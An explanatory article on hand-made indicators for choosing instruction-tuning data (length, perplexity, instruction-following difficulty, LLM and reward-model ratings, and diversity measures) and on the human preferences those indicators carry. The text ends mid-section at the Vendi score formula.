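# Hand-made quality indicators for choosing instruction-tuning data, and the human preferences they may carry

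## What instruction-tuning data selection is, and the charge against hand-made indicators

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains a pretrained language model on pairs of instructions and responses so that it learns to answer requests. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. A model with only this training continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks.

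Developers usually have more instruction-response pairs than they want to use. The full collection is the candidate pool, and the amount they plan to use, counted in examples or tokens, is the budget. They often select pairs by ranking them on a hand-designed measure, or indicator, such as response length or a quality rating from another model. Critics object that such indicators don't account for how an example affects the model trained on it, and that they bring in people's ideas of what good data looks like.

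### How the training works

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, turned articles from the how-to site wikiHow into training pairs. The title, for instance "How to cook an omelette?", became the instruction, and the body of the article became the response. In training, the model reads the instruction and predicts the response one token at a time. Each time, the training program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that really comes next, and adjusts the model to raise it. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the standard quantity to minimise, the loss, as

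$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|}\log p\left(r_{i,j}\mid P_i,\,r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,j-1}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|R_i|}$$

where $P_i$ is the prompt of pair $i$, $R_i$ its response, $r_{i,j}$ the $j$-th token of that response and $|R_i|$ the response's length. The prompt shapes the predictions but adds no terms of its own. The average runs over tokens and not over pairs, so a response of 1,000 tokens weighs ten times as much as one of 100. A rule that prefers long responses therefore changes the amount of training signal per example as well as the choice of examples.

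This loss is a convention. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models, using 35 weightings of prompt and response tokens for each of 15 pairings of model and dataset. The standard weighting never gave the best average score, and the best weighting beat it by about 6.55% on average. Some of that gap is expected, because the best of the 35 weightings was chosen using the same benchmarks that measured its lead. Still, how useful an example is for training depends partly on the loss.

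Perplexity comes from the same arithmetic. For a single response of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p(y_k\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})\right)$$

with $x$ the instruction and $y_k$ the response's tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower values mean a more expected text. Low perplexity and good answers can come apart. As Zhou and colleagues kept training their model, its perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples rose, normally a sign of overfitting, while the grades ChatGPT gave its answers rose too. They ended up choosing the stopping point by hand, on 50 development prompts.

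### Why train on less than everything

Two datasets from 2023 shaped the discussion. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, write about 52,000 more for under $500. Training Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data cost less than another $100. In a blind comparison, the tuned model won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times, though the judges were five of the student authors. Taori and colleagues also noticed that Alpaca's answers were shorter than ChatGPT's, and attributed this to text-davinci-003's short outputs.

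Zhou and colleagues built LIMA by tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from community websites and 50 from an existing task collection, and wrote responses for the other 200 themselves. Crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a LLaMA of the same size tuned on all of Alpaca, a dataset 52 times as large. This result became the standard argument for choosing quality over quantity, but the two training sets differed in much more than size. People wrote most of the responses in LIMA's training set, and some were very long (the wikiHow articles average 1,811 tokens).

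In a smaller but more telling experiment in the same paper, Zhou and colleagues tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,000 question-and-answer pairs from the Stack Exchange forums, once with their filters and once without. The model tuned on filtered data scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a six-point scale graded by ChatGPT. Using up to sixteen times as much filtered data brought no further gain. The filters combined user votes with rules about length and style, so we can't tell from this result which of these caused the improvement.

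Selection today aims to make training cheaper and to produce a model that follows instructions better, the same two aims that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give for the field in *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning*.

### The selection problem

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, state the task formally. Given a pool $D$ and a budget of $B$ examples, find

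$$S^{*}=\arg\min_{S\subseteq D,\;|S|=B}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim T}\left[\ell(\theta_S;z)\right]$$

Here $\theta_S$ is the model after training on the subset $S$, and $\ell(\theta_S;z)$ is its loss on an example $z$ from the target task $T$. Developers cannot see the future requests that make up $T$, so they use a sample of similar requests, called an assessment set.

Developers can measure the value of one subset by training a model on it and testing the result, but *DsDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) points out that finding the best subset this way means training a model on every possible subset. Nobody can do that, since the number of ways to choose 1,000 examples from Alpaca's 52,002 has more than 2,000 digits. In practice, developers choose between rules for picking subsets. *Data-efficient LLM Fine-tuning for Code Generation* (2025) defines the problem as finding the selection strategy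 whose subset gives the best trained model within the budget. An indicator is one such strategy. Using one that scores examples one at a time means assuming that an example's value does not depend on what else is in the set.

Judging what is "best" requires a measure. One option is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, and IFEval contains instructions whose fulfilment a program can check. For open-ended answers, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare responses. In *RICo*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score pairs of answers from 1 to 10, and submitted each pair twice with the order reversed because judges can favour an answer for its position. A reward model also gives responses numerical scores, but developers train it for this on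 comparisons that record which of two responses someone preferred.

Judges and reward models can also rate training examples before training. When the same judge selects the data and grades the trained model, the model can score higher without being better, because it was trained on examples that match the judge's preferences.

Any selection rule should at least beat a random baseline, which is a model trained on a randomly drawn subset of the same size. Nayak and colleagues draw three such subsets uniformly without replacement and average over the three resulting models. Comparing a selected subset with the full dataset does not replace this test. When Yang and colleagues tuned an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 on a random 15% of Alpaca, it averaged 40.52 over 12 benchmarks, against 37.95 for the whole dataset. If a rule's subset beats the full dataset by two points, the entire gain may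 therefore come from the smaller size.

### The two complaints

Yang and colleagues built RICo to estimate each example's contribution by placing the example in the model's prompt and measuring how well the model then predicts other answers. They justify RICo with two complaints about hand-made indicators, and they word the first in two ways. In their introduction, they write that indicators "do not directly assess training impact", but in their review of earlier work, they write that indicators "may not fully capture the true training impact". They kept both wordings in the conference version, *RICO* (2026).

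The introduction's wording is true almost by definition, since counting the tokens in a response involves no training. But it is a weak criticism, because an indirect measure can still be useful, as a thermometer is to a doctor checking for infection. The other wording is an empirical claim that ranking a pool by the indicator and ranking it by training impact will give orders that differ enough to matter. Only experiments can settle that, and the answer may vary with the indicator, the pool and the model.

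The second complaint is that indicators "can introduce human inductive bias". The RICo experiments compare benchmark scores and judge verdicts, which bear on the first complaint, but none of them measures whose preferences a selected subset carries. The paper also applies the label "heuristic" broadly. An appendix lists 18 earlier methods as heuristic, including one whose title mentions Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint result among its contributors. That method is an odd fit for a
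 category of measures that ignore training impact.

Engstrom and colleagues had made a similar case against filtering pretraining data by "human notions of data quality". They tested two standard methods that select web text for its resemblance to a trusted source or a target task, and neither consistently beat random selection. Their own method, which estimates how training examples affect the trained model's loss, did better, though for some tasks the text it chose looked like nonsense. Human intuition was a poor guide in these experiments, but the models in the main comparison had only 125 million parameters and the data was raw web text, so the result supports the complaint about instruction tuning only by analogy.

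Either complaint can be true without the other. If responses with bullet points improved a model on every test, a rule that favoured them would predict training impact well but still fill the data with one layout. Random selection favours no kind of response, but it can't predict training impact.

Real filters can also improve results while carrying a bias towards unrelated features, such as length. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports this for classifiers that filter pretraining text by its resemblance to a high-quality reference set. In one case the length bias persisted after the researchers removed the long documents from the reference set, and disappeared only when they also matched the lengths of the contrasting examples.

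*Safactory* (2026) reports a test of nine instruction-data scorers, which are the rules or models that compute indicators. Each scorer rated all of Alpaca and selected 9,000 examples, which were used to tune a Qwen2.5-7B model. One quality scorer favoured long, well-formatted responses, which improved conversational ability. Another similarly favoured natural long-form conversation but dropped most of the concise mathematics, and the model tuned on its selection scored 14.5 overall, below the 18.1 of the model tuned on all of Alpaca. The developers also used the test to introduce their own rival scorer, so they had reason to show single indicators at their worst.

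A hand-made indicator can still predict how useful data will be in training. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) found that a simple ratio of response length to prompt length predicted this better than the common alternatives it tested.

### What "inductive bias" means here

In machine learning, "inductive bias" normally describes the learner. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, define it as whatever lets a learning algorithm prefer one solution over another independently of the data it has observed. Fitting a straight line to points, for example, assumes in advance that the relation is linear. The bias can also be in a model's architecture. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, replaced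 standard functions inside small language models with versions tuned to a particular dataset, changing only 128 numbers. Performance or training efficiency improved on all seven datasets tested, although versions tuned on mathematics did poorly on ordinary language.

A learner needs this kind of bias to generalise, because many solutions fit any finite set of data and it must prefer some over others. Battaglia and colleagues note that the bias does harm when it does not match the problem.

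Yang and colleagues instead use "human inductive bias" to mean people's assumptions about what good data looks like, built into a selection rule. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the phrase in nearly the same sense, for preferences, priors or assumptions that humans rely on in thinking. Its examples include the rules that an answer with more upvotes is better and that people prefer a GPT-4 response to one from GPT-3.5. Such a rule may well be right, since the term refers only to where the rule came from.

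### How preference gets in

Preference can enter data selection through the designer's choice of indicator, annotators' labels, and a judge model's tendencies. LIMA has traces of all three.

The designers' preferences are the easiest to identify because the designers wrote them down. Zhou and colleagues discarded Stack Exchange answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, along with answers written in the first person. In the responses they wrote themselves, they aimed for a uniform tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. They had some evidence for this preference, since they reported that the format generally improved the model in preliminary experiments.

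Designers have this much freedom because "quality" has no settled meaning. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) uses the term to cover factual errors, inconsistent formatting and the amount of padding in a training batch. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) observes that pretraining filters often treat Wikipedia, books, patents and journal articles as the standard for good text, and warns that filtering can further marginalise communities whose writing is not usually considered high quality. Methods that measure training impact directly also depend on a designer's judgement, because somebody has to choose the assessment set. RICo's assessment set was 1,020 instructions from three public datasets, two of which have responses written by OpenAI's models.

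An indicator based on votes or ratings depends on the people who gave them. LIMA used Stack Exchange answers only if they had a score of at least 10 from the site's users. It did not rely on votes for Reddit, where the most popular answers tended to be jokes or trolling, so those examples were picked by hand. Upvotes reflect what a particular community rewards. Paid annotators also disagree with each other. In the LIMA study, pairs of human raters agreed 78% to 82% of the time, with partial credit for ties.

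Reward models learn from such labels. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) tested ten language models on a public set of human preferences, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. None reached 0.74 from the text alone. Adding explicit features, including response length and signs of refusal, raised the best result to 0.84. Surface features therefore helped predict which response people chose, although each had only a weak effect by itself.

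A judge model's habits are harder to separate from human taste because the two agree so well on average. GPT-4 agreed with LIMA's human raters 78% to 79% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. But an agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements consistently favor one kind of answer. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) gives an example of such a bias. It used GPT-4o, with the prompt from the LIMA paper, to compare a model tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one tuned on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA model won more of the comparisons on mathematics questions, even though it got a significant number of them wrong.

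## Indicators that score one example: length, difficulty and judged quality

An indicator that scores examples one at a time can be a token count, a number computed from a language model's probabilities, or a rating. Its designer has to decide which end of the scale counts as good, and designers have not always agreed.

### Length

Length takes very little compute to measure, because it requires a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but no language model. The designer still has to choose which length to count. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, tried instruction length as a simple measure of complexity and response length as a simple measure of quality, keeping the 6,000 longest each time. The first rule relies on long requests being demanding, though a request can also be long because someone pasted an article into it. The second relies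 on fuller answers being better.

Necula and colleagues use two other counts. With $|P|$ for the number of tokens in the prompt and $|R|$ for the number in the response, they are

$$\text{total length}=|P|+|R|,\qquad \text{response ratio}=\frac{|R|}{|P|}$$

Two examples with about the same total length can have very different response ratios. In FLAN, a large collection of instruction datasets, one example contains a long Yelp review and asks for its sentiment, and the answer is the single word "positive". Another asks for a positive Yelp review, and the answer is a full review, so its response ratio is far higher. A preference for high ratios reflects the idea that training tokens are best used on answers, because the standard loss covers only the response.

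A high response ratio does not necessarily mean a long answer. Necula and colleagues sorted each dataset by response ratio and cut it into three bins with roughly equal numbers of tokens. In FLAN's top bin, the median prompt had 44 tokens and the median answer had 24.5, compared with 113.5 and 3 in the two lower bins. In the top bin of Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks with written definitions, the median answer had only 9 tokens, compared with 1 in the lower bins. The ratio therefore mostly separates sentences from one-word labels in these pools. In a pool where nearly every answer is already a paragraph, it would separate different kinds of answers.

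The ratio of response length to prompt length also depends on formatting. Necula and colleagues count the headers that mark the task definition, the input and the response as part of the prompt. A pair with a 10-token prompt and a 20-token response has a ratio of 2.0, and a pair with a 100-token prompt and a 150-token response has a ratio of 1.5. If the template adds 20 tokens of headers to each prompt, the ratios become 0.67 and 1.25, so the second pair now has the higher ratio.

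A rule that keeps the longest responses has no upper limit, whereas LIMA's filter for Stack Exchange answers set both a minimum and a maximum length. Necula and colleagues warn that response ratio may undervalue short answers that are correct and useful, and they don't recommend any single measure as a universal filter.

### Perplexity

Scoring by perplexity requires a language model. Liu and colleagues computed the perplexity of each response with the pretrained model, before any instruction tuning, and treated a high value as a sign of difficulty, on the view that a model has most to learn from answers it would not have predicted. Other developers have selected for low perplexity because they think a very unexpected response is probably noise, or is too far from what the model can already do. Both ideas are reasonable, but developers can't tell from perplexity alone which one applies, because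 a garbled sentence and a difficult proof may have the same score.

Liu and colleagues found that the examples with the highest perplexity typically had very short responses. An answer can open in many ways, so its first token is often hard to predict. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so a short answer is likely to score high because it has few later tokens to offset the first. If a model gives the first token a probability of 1 in 100 and every later token a probability of 1 in 2, a one-token answer has a perplexity of 100 and a 50-token answer has a perplexity of about 2.2. Selecting for high perplexity to find difficult material can therefore fill the selected data with labels and one-word replies.

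### Instruction-following difficulty

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, proposed a score that tries to separate the difficulty of following the instruction from the difficulty of the response's own text. A poem may be hard to predict whatever the instruction was. They therefore measure the loss on the response twice, once with the instruction in front of it and once without:

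$$\mathrm{IFD}_{\text{loss}}=\frac{L(y\mid x)}{L(y)}$$

Here $L(y\mid x)$ is the average loss over the $N$ tokens of the response $y$ given the instruction $x$, and $L(y)$ is the same average without $x$. A score near 0 means the instruction makes the response easy to predict, and a score near 1 means the instruction hardly helps. Li and colleagues call this score instruction-following difficulty (IFD) and treat high scores as good.

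Li and colleagues first group the instructions into 100 clusters by similarity, take ten examples from each, and train LLaMA-7B on those 1,000 examples for a single pass. After this brief training, the model scores the whole pool. They discard every example that scores above 1 and keep the highest-scoring part of the rest, suggesting the top 10% as a safe choice. For the later LLaMA 2 models, they skip the brief training and score the data with the pretrained model, which is simpler, although they still regard the brief training as the better method in principle.

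The cut-off excludes scores above 1 because they mean the instruction made the response harder to predict, so the two probably don't belong together. That seems sensible for a score of 2. But the cut-off is hard to reconcile with the preference for high scores, because an example at 0.99 counts as one of the most valuable in the pool and one at 1.01 counts as defective, even though the instruction made almost no difference in either case.

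Later papers changed the formula and kept the name. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, define IFD as a ratio of perplexities, and so does *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026):

$$\mathrm{IFD}_{\text{PPL}}=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}=\exp\big(L(y\mid x)-L(y)\big)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so dividing two perplexities amounts to subtracting two losses. The original score depends on the proportion by which the instruction reduces the loss, and the newer one on the absolute reduction. Both equal 1 when the instruction has no effect, so a cut-off at 1 removes the same examples under either formula. The two scores can rank examples below 1 differently, as four Alpaca examples from the 2023 paper show. The last column of the table is calculated from the losses printed in that paper.

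| Example | Loss without instruction | Loss with instruction | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the emotion in a tweet | 6.593 | 0.601 | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| Give a famous quote from *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.497 | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Summarise a conversation about car maintenance | 1.667 | 0.599 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Describe the coronavirus briefly | 0.761 | 0.696 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

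In the first example, the tweet's author complains of being "so frustrated" and the correct response is "Frustration". Without the tweet, the model has no context pointing to that word, and its loss is 6.593, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 730. With the tweet and the question in the prompt, the loss falls to 0.601 and the perplexity to about 1.8. The original IFD is 0.601 divided by 6.593, or 0.09, and the perplexity version is 1.8 divided by 730, or 0.0025. Both scores mark the example as very easy, so the rule rejects it.

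The two formulas disagree on the second example. The response is the opening sentence of the novel, which the model has learned so well that its loss is low even without the instruction. The instruction removes 95% of that loss, which gives the lowest ratio of losses in the table. Perplexity falls only from about 1.6 to 1.03, so under the perplexity formula the quote scores higher than the summary about car maintenance. In general, the perplexity version gives higher scores to responses that the model already finds predictable. Selecting "by IFD" is therefore an incomplete rule unless the developer specifies the formula.

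The perplexity version also has an exact meaning in information theory. Its negative logarithm is

$$-\log \mathrm{IFD}_{\text{PPL}}=\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

which is the pointwise mutual information between instruction and response, divided by the length of the response. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more likely one thing becomes once the other is known. Li and colleagues noted in 2023 that their score was related to this quantity. Selecting for high IFD therefore means selecting the pairs in which the instruction tells the model least about the response, as long as it tells the model something.

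An example can get a high IFD without being hard, because a response that provides its own context makes the instruction redundant. The coronavirus response begins "Coronavirus is a type of virus", and after those words the model hardly needs the instruction to predict what the rest will be about. Li and colleagues equate a high IFD with difficulty and take the score of 0.91 as evidence that the model is poor at following the instruction, but redundancy explains the score at least as well. Most long explanatory answers provide their own context in this way.

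Very short answers tend to get low IFD scores because the denominator, their loss without the instruction, is high for the same reason that their perplexity is high. Li and colleagues noticed this effect and considered it a good feature of the method. It also means that IFD can still favour longer answers, although they designed it to factor out the effect of the response's own text.

The tasks at each end of the Alpaca ranking fit this account. Among the top 5% of examples by IFD, the most common verb-object pairs in the instructions were "write story" (119 examples), "generate story" (98) and "generate list" (66). In the bottom 5% they were "rewrite sentence" (155) and "edit sentence" (89). Li and colleagues conclude that IFD selects instructions that need creativity and deep understanding. They also had ChatGPT rate a sample of 100 examples from the two ends, and it rated the high-IFD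 instructions higher for scope, complexity, depth and knowledge required, and lower for clarity and simplicity. The low-IFD examples might well be more useful to someone who mostly wants sentences edited.

IFD, which scores how little an instruction helps a model predict the response, has also come to be used as a measure of quality. *T-SHIRT* (2025), a later selection method, sets out to select on quality alone and uses IFD to measure it.

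### Superfiltering, or scoring with GPT-2

The original procedure runs a seven-billion-parameter model over every example twice. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues replaced that model with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and used it without a practice stage. GPT-2 computes the perplexity version of IFD for each example, and the developer keeps the examples with the highest scores under 1. Scoring Alpaca took 8 minutes with GPT-2, compared with 161 minutes with LLaMA2-7B. The GPT-2 method also needs only a consumer graphics card with about 6 gigabytes of memory.

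The argument for using such a weak scorer is that models of different sizes put examples in a similar order. Li and colleagues compared the IFD rankings from GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.68 on Alpaca, 0.79 on a version of Alpaca with answers written by GPT-4, and 0.80 on WizardLM, a set of more elaborate instructions. Perplexity values varied widely between models, but the perplexity rankings also agreed fairly well.

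However, GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B agree much less at the top of the ranking, which is the only part used for selection. When each model selected 5% of Alpaca, the two selections shared 28% of their examples. Random selections would share about 5%, so the two models' scores clearly reflect something in common. The overlap was 24% for the GPT-4 answers and 42% for WizardLM. A larger scorer doesn't reliably increase the overlap. GPT-2 XL, which is about twelve times as large as GPT-2, shared only 18% of its selection with LLaMA2-7B on the GPT-4 answers.

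In the 2023 paper, IFD was specific to a model and was meant to measure which examples were still difficult for it. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues suggest that difficult examples are probably difficult for models in general. If that is right, the score mostly describes the text, not the particular model in training. The low overlap suggests that it's only partly right, and that a developer who uses GPT-2 for speed also gets a different dataset.

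### Ratings from a prompted language model

A developer can also ask a language model to rate quality directly, rather than derive it from probabilities. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT each Alpaca instruction with its input and response, and asked for a score from 0 to 5. The prompt lets the user choose which property to rate, and they chose "accuracy" because they thought it closely matched what people expect of a response. ChatGPT had to write the score on the first line and an explanation below it. Because a language model writes from left to right, the explanation could not inform the score.

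Chen and colleagues then looked at a histogram of the scores and set the cut-off at 4.5, which kept 9,229 of the 52,002 examples (18%). A cut-off of 4.0 would have kept about 39,000 (75%). Because ChatGPT gave scores in steps of half a point, roughly 30,000 examples must have scored exactly 4.0. A developer who wanted 20,000 examples would have needed another rule to choose among those tied at 4.0.

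The wording of the prompt and the choice of judge also change the selection. When Chen and colleagues replaced "accuracy" with "helpfulness" in the prompt, they trained on a selection of about 2,000 examples. When they used Anthropic's Claude 2 as the judge, the scores were whole numbers, and the selection had about 8,000 examples. They suggest that finer distinctions would require a wider scale.

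ChatGPT did not rate strictly on accuracy. Chen and colleagues also had it rate Dolly, a set of 15,000 pairs written by people, and published some of its explanations. One pair asks what a bicameral legislature is and answers, "A legislative body comprised of two separate chambers." ChatGPT called this accurate, clear and concise, but gave it 4.0 because it could have included more information or examples. Another instruction asks for at least seven crops grown in California. The response lists seven and also got 4.0, because the list could have been more comprehensive. Both answers are correct and do what the user asked, but they fall below the cut-off.

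Short answers did not always lose points. ChatGPT gave "George Washington" a 5 as the name of the first American president, and it marked a good explanation of why the sky is blue down to 4.5, partly for being lengthy. Still, ChatGPT's explanations of its scores show that a rating labelled "accuracy" can partly reflect a preference for more detail. The filter also cut programming examples more heavily than others, though nobody had chosen this. It kept 85 of the 718 Alpaca examples that mentioned Python, Java, C++ or C#, or about 12%, compared with 18% of the whole pool.

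Rating a large pool with a commercial model also takes time and money. In the *Superfiltering* comparison, Li and colleagues report that rating Alpaca took 120 minutes, and note that the provider's rate limits constrain the speed. Liu and colleagues had pools of 100,000 and 300,000 examples, but had ChatGPT rate only 50,000 from each to save money.

### Reward-model scores

A reward model can score an example without a prompt about criteria, because the criteria are already in its training data. *MoDS* (Du, Zong and Zhang, 2023) uses a reward model as the first stage of a longer selection procedure. The model comes from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, and was trained on four kinds of human feedback data. It takes the instruction, input and response and outputs an unbounded score.

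Du and colleagues kept Alpaca examples with scores above 0. Among their examples from the pool, a one-sentence definition of economics scored 6.44, and a response that gave $2^3+3^2$ as 11 instead of 17 scored −3.09. A third response narrowly missed the cut-off at −0.006. Its instruction was to assign a task to the design team, and it merely stated that the team had been assigned the task.

There is no strong reason to set the threshold at zero. Comparisons between two responses to the same prompt train a reward model only on differences in score, so they don't determine where zero falls. They also do little to make scores comparable between prompts, yet a selection rule compares the score for the definition of economics directly with the score for the arithmetic problem. Du and colleagues changed the threshold when they changed pools, requiring a score above 1 for a mixture of 214,526 examples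 from six sources.

After the quality filter, Du and colleagues chose a varied starting set, tuned LLaMA 2 on it, and had the tuned model answer all the instructions that had passed the filter. The same reward model then scored these answers. This time a low score counted in an instruction's favour, because it suggested that the tuned model could not yet handle that kind of request. They call this property "necessity". The threshold was −1 for the mixture and again 0 for Alpaca.

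The necessity stage partly answers the complaint that indicators ignore the model being trained, because it selects examples this model gets wrong. But it doesn't measure how training on an example would change the model. A model may fail at an instruction because it lacks the knowledge or skill, and one more example may not supply that. The stage also applies the same learned preferences twice, first to judge whether the reference answer is good and then whether the model's answer is bad.

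Li and colleagues report that scoring Alpaca with this reward model took 1,400 minutes, the longest of any method they compared. The time probably reflects how they ran the model more than the method itself, because the reward model is much smaller than LLaMA2-7B, which finished its scoring in 161 minutes.

### Deita's complexity and quality scorers

Liu and colleagues built Deita, a family of models tuned on automatically selected data, and wanted finer distinctions than a judge gives when it scores one example at a time. They had several existing measures of complexity for comparison. One has ChatGPT rate an instruction's difficulty from 1 to 10. Another has ChatGPT turn the instruction into a tree of its parts and counts the nodes. A third, from the InsTag tool, counts the topic and intention tags that a language model attaches to the example. By the last two measures, an example with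 more parts is more complex.

Their own complexity scorer starts from 2,000 examples drawn at random from Alpaca. ChatGPT rewrites each instruction to make it harder, by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones or asking for more reasoning steps. Each rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words. After five rounds, each instruction has six versions, including the original.

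ChatGPT then receives all six versions in one prompt and ranks and scores them for difficulty and complexity. Scores run from 1 to 5, with an extra score of 6 for questions too complex for ChatGPT to answer. Liu and colleagues used these scores to train a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to predict the score from the instruction alone. The trained model then scores the full pool.

The quality scorer works the same way on responses. The instruction stays fixed while ChatGPT rewrites the response over five rounds to make it more helpful, relevant, deep, creative or detailed. ChatGPT then ranks the versions on the same qualities, plus accuracy, and a second LLaMA model learns to predict the scores from the instruction and response together. A score of 6 means the response is so well written that nobody could improve it.

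This arrangement limits the cost of using ChatGPT, because training the two scorers takes about 20,000 rewrites and 4,000 rankings in total, however large the pool is. Applying the scorers still requires running a seven-billion-parameter model over every example, which takes far more compute than counting tokens.

Showing ChatGPT the versions side by side spread the scores out. One printed example starts with the instruction "Create a birthday wish for someone who loves animals." When ChatGPT rated four versions of it separately on the ten-point scale, the scores were 8, 8, 7 and 8. When it ranked them together, the scores were 1, 2, 4 and 6. But much of the added complexity is vocabulary. Dogs and cats become "canines" and "felines", and the birthday becomes a "festive occasion". The task gains a few requirements but is still to write a birthday message, and it is hard to see why the last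 version would be too complex for ChatGPT to answer.

Several design choices bias the scores. ChatGPT both writes the harder versions and rates their difficulty, so the scorer is trained on a single model's ratings. The complexity prompt includes a sample answer that gives item 1 a score of 1 and item 2 a score of 2. If the versions appeared in the order of rewriting, this sample could have led ChatGPT to score later versions higher. Liu and colleagues also score each turn of a conversation separately and add the scores, so ten easy turns at 1 point each outrank a single request with a score of 6.

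Choosing the examples with the highest complexity scores may also favour those with the least reliable answers. The highest scores go to questions that ChatGPT marked as beyond its own ability, and ChatGPT wrote the answers in much of the larger pool. This is presumably one reason to score quality separately.

That second score can favor a response that doesn't follow the user's instruction. In another example from Liu and colleagues, the instruction is to write three new lines for an incomplete poem. Rated separately, all four versions of the response got 4.5. Ranked together, the versions with three lines got 2, 3 and 4, and the version with nine lines got 5.

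## Diversity measures and rules that combine several indicators

How much an example adds to a dataset depends on what else the developer has chosen. If a pool contains an excellent explanation of photosynthesis and an exact copy of it, an indicator that scores one example at a time gives both the same score. A rule that keeps the highest-scoring examples then keeps both, although the copy adds almost nothing. Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, therefore treat diversity as a property of the whole dataset.

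This makes diversity harder to maximise than quality. Sorting the pool by quality finds the set with the highest total quality but not the most diverse set, and comparing every possible set is impractical. Most rules therefore build the selection greedily, adding one example at a time and checking each candidate against the examples already selected.

### Distances between texts

Many diversity measures first turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a language model so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

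The simplest measure adds up the distances between all pairs of examples, but it can miss repetition completely. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) made sets of 10,000 examples by copying 100 examples 100 times each. These sets scored 0.634, the same as random draws from the full pool, because only about 1% of the pairs in such a set are copies of each other and the rest are as far apart as pairs in a random draw.

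Averaging each example's distance to its nearest neighbour detects copies but penalises them too heavily. If every example in a set is duplicated, each one's nearest neighbour is at distance zero, so the set scores zero, the same as a set that repeats a single text 10,000 times.

Other measures ask how well the selection covers the pool. In k-center selection, the developer looks for $k$ examples that leave no example in the pool far from its nearest selected one:

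$$\min_{S\subseteq D,\;|S|=k}\;\max_{x\in D}\;\min_{s\in S}\;d(x,s)$$

The greedy version repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything selected so far. This can favour bad data, because corrupted or meaningless text is often far from everything else. Yang, Nan and colleagues noticed that short examples were often low quality and far from the others, so they removed everything under 256 tokens before measuring diversity. Their results therefore come from pools already filtered by length.

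Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, use the facility location function, which adds up coverage over the whole pool $V$:

$$d(A)=\sum_{v\in V}\max_{a\in A}\mathrm{sim}(a,v)$$

The facility-location score adds up the similarity between each example $v$ in the pool and the closest example in the selection $A$. A subject with 10,000 examples in the pool therefore counts for much more than a subject with ten, whereas k-center selection depends only on the worst-covered example. Researchers call both of these diversity, but facility location favors selections that represent the pool and k-center favors those that reach its edges.

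### Tags and effective numbers

Tags are a more readable way to measure variety. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write tags, in its own words, for the intentions behind each query. This produced over 100,000 distinct tags, many of them variants such as "information request" and "request for information". They dropped tags that occurred fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541, and then merged variants and near-synonyms to reach 6,587. They also combined tags that almost always appeared together. They measured a dataset's diversity as the share of all the tags that it covers.

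Liu and colleagues tested a selection rule that adds an example only if it brings at least one new tag. Very rare kinds of request don't count as new under this rule, because the cut-off at 20 uses has removed their tags. Larger datasets also tend to score higher, since they have more chances to include each tag.

The Vendi score, from *The Vendi Score* (2022), measures diversity as an effective number of distinct items. The developer computes the similarity between every pair of the $n$ examples, divides the resulting matrix by $n$, and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

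$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

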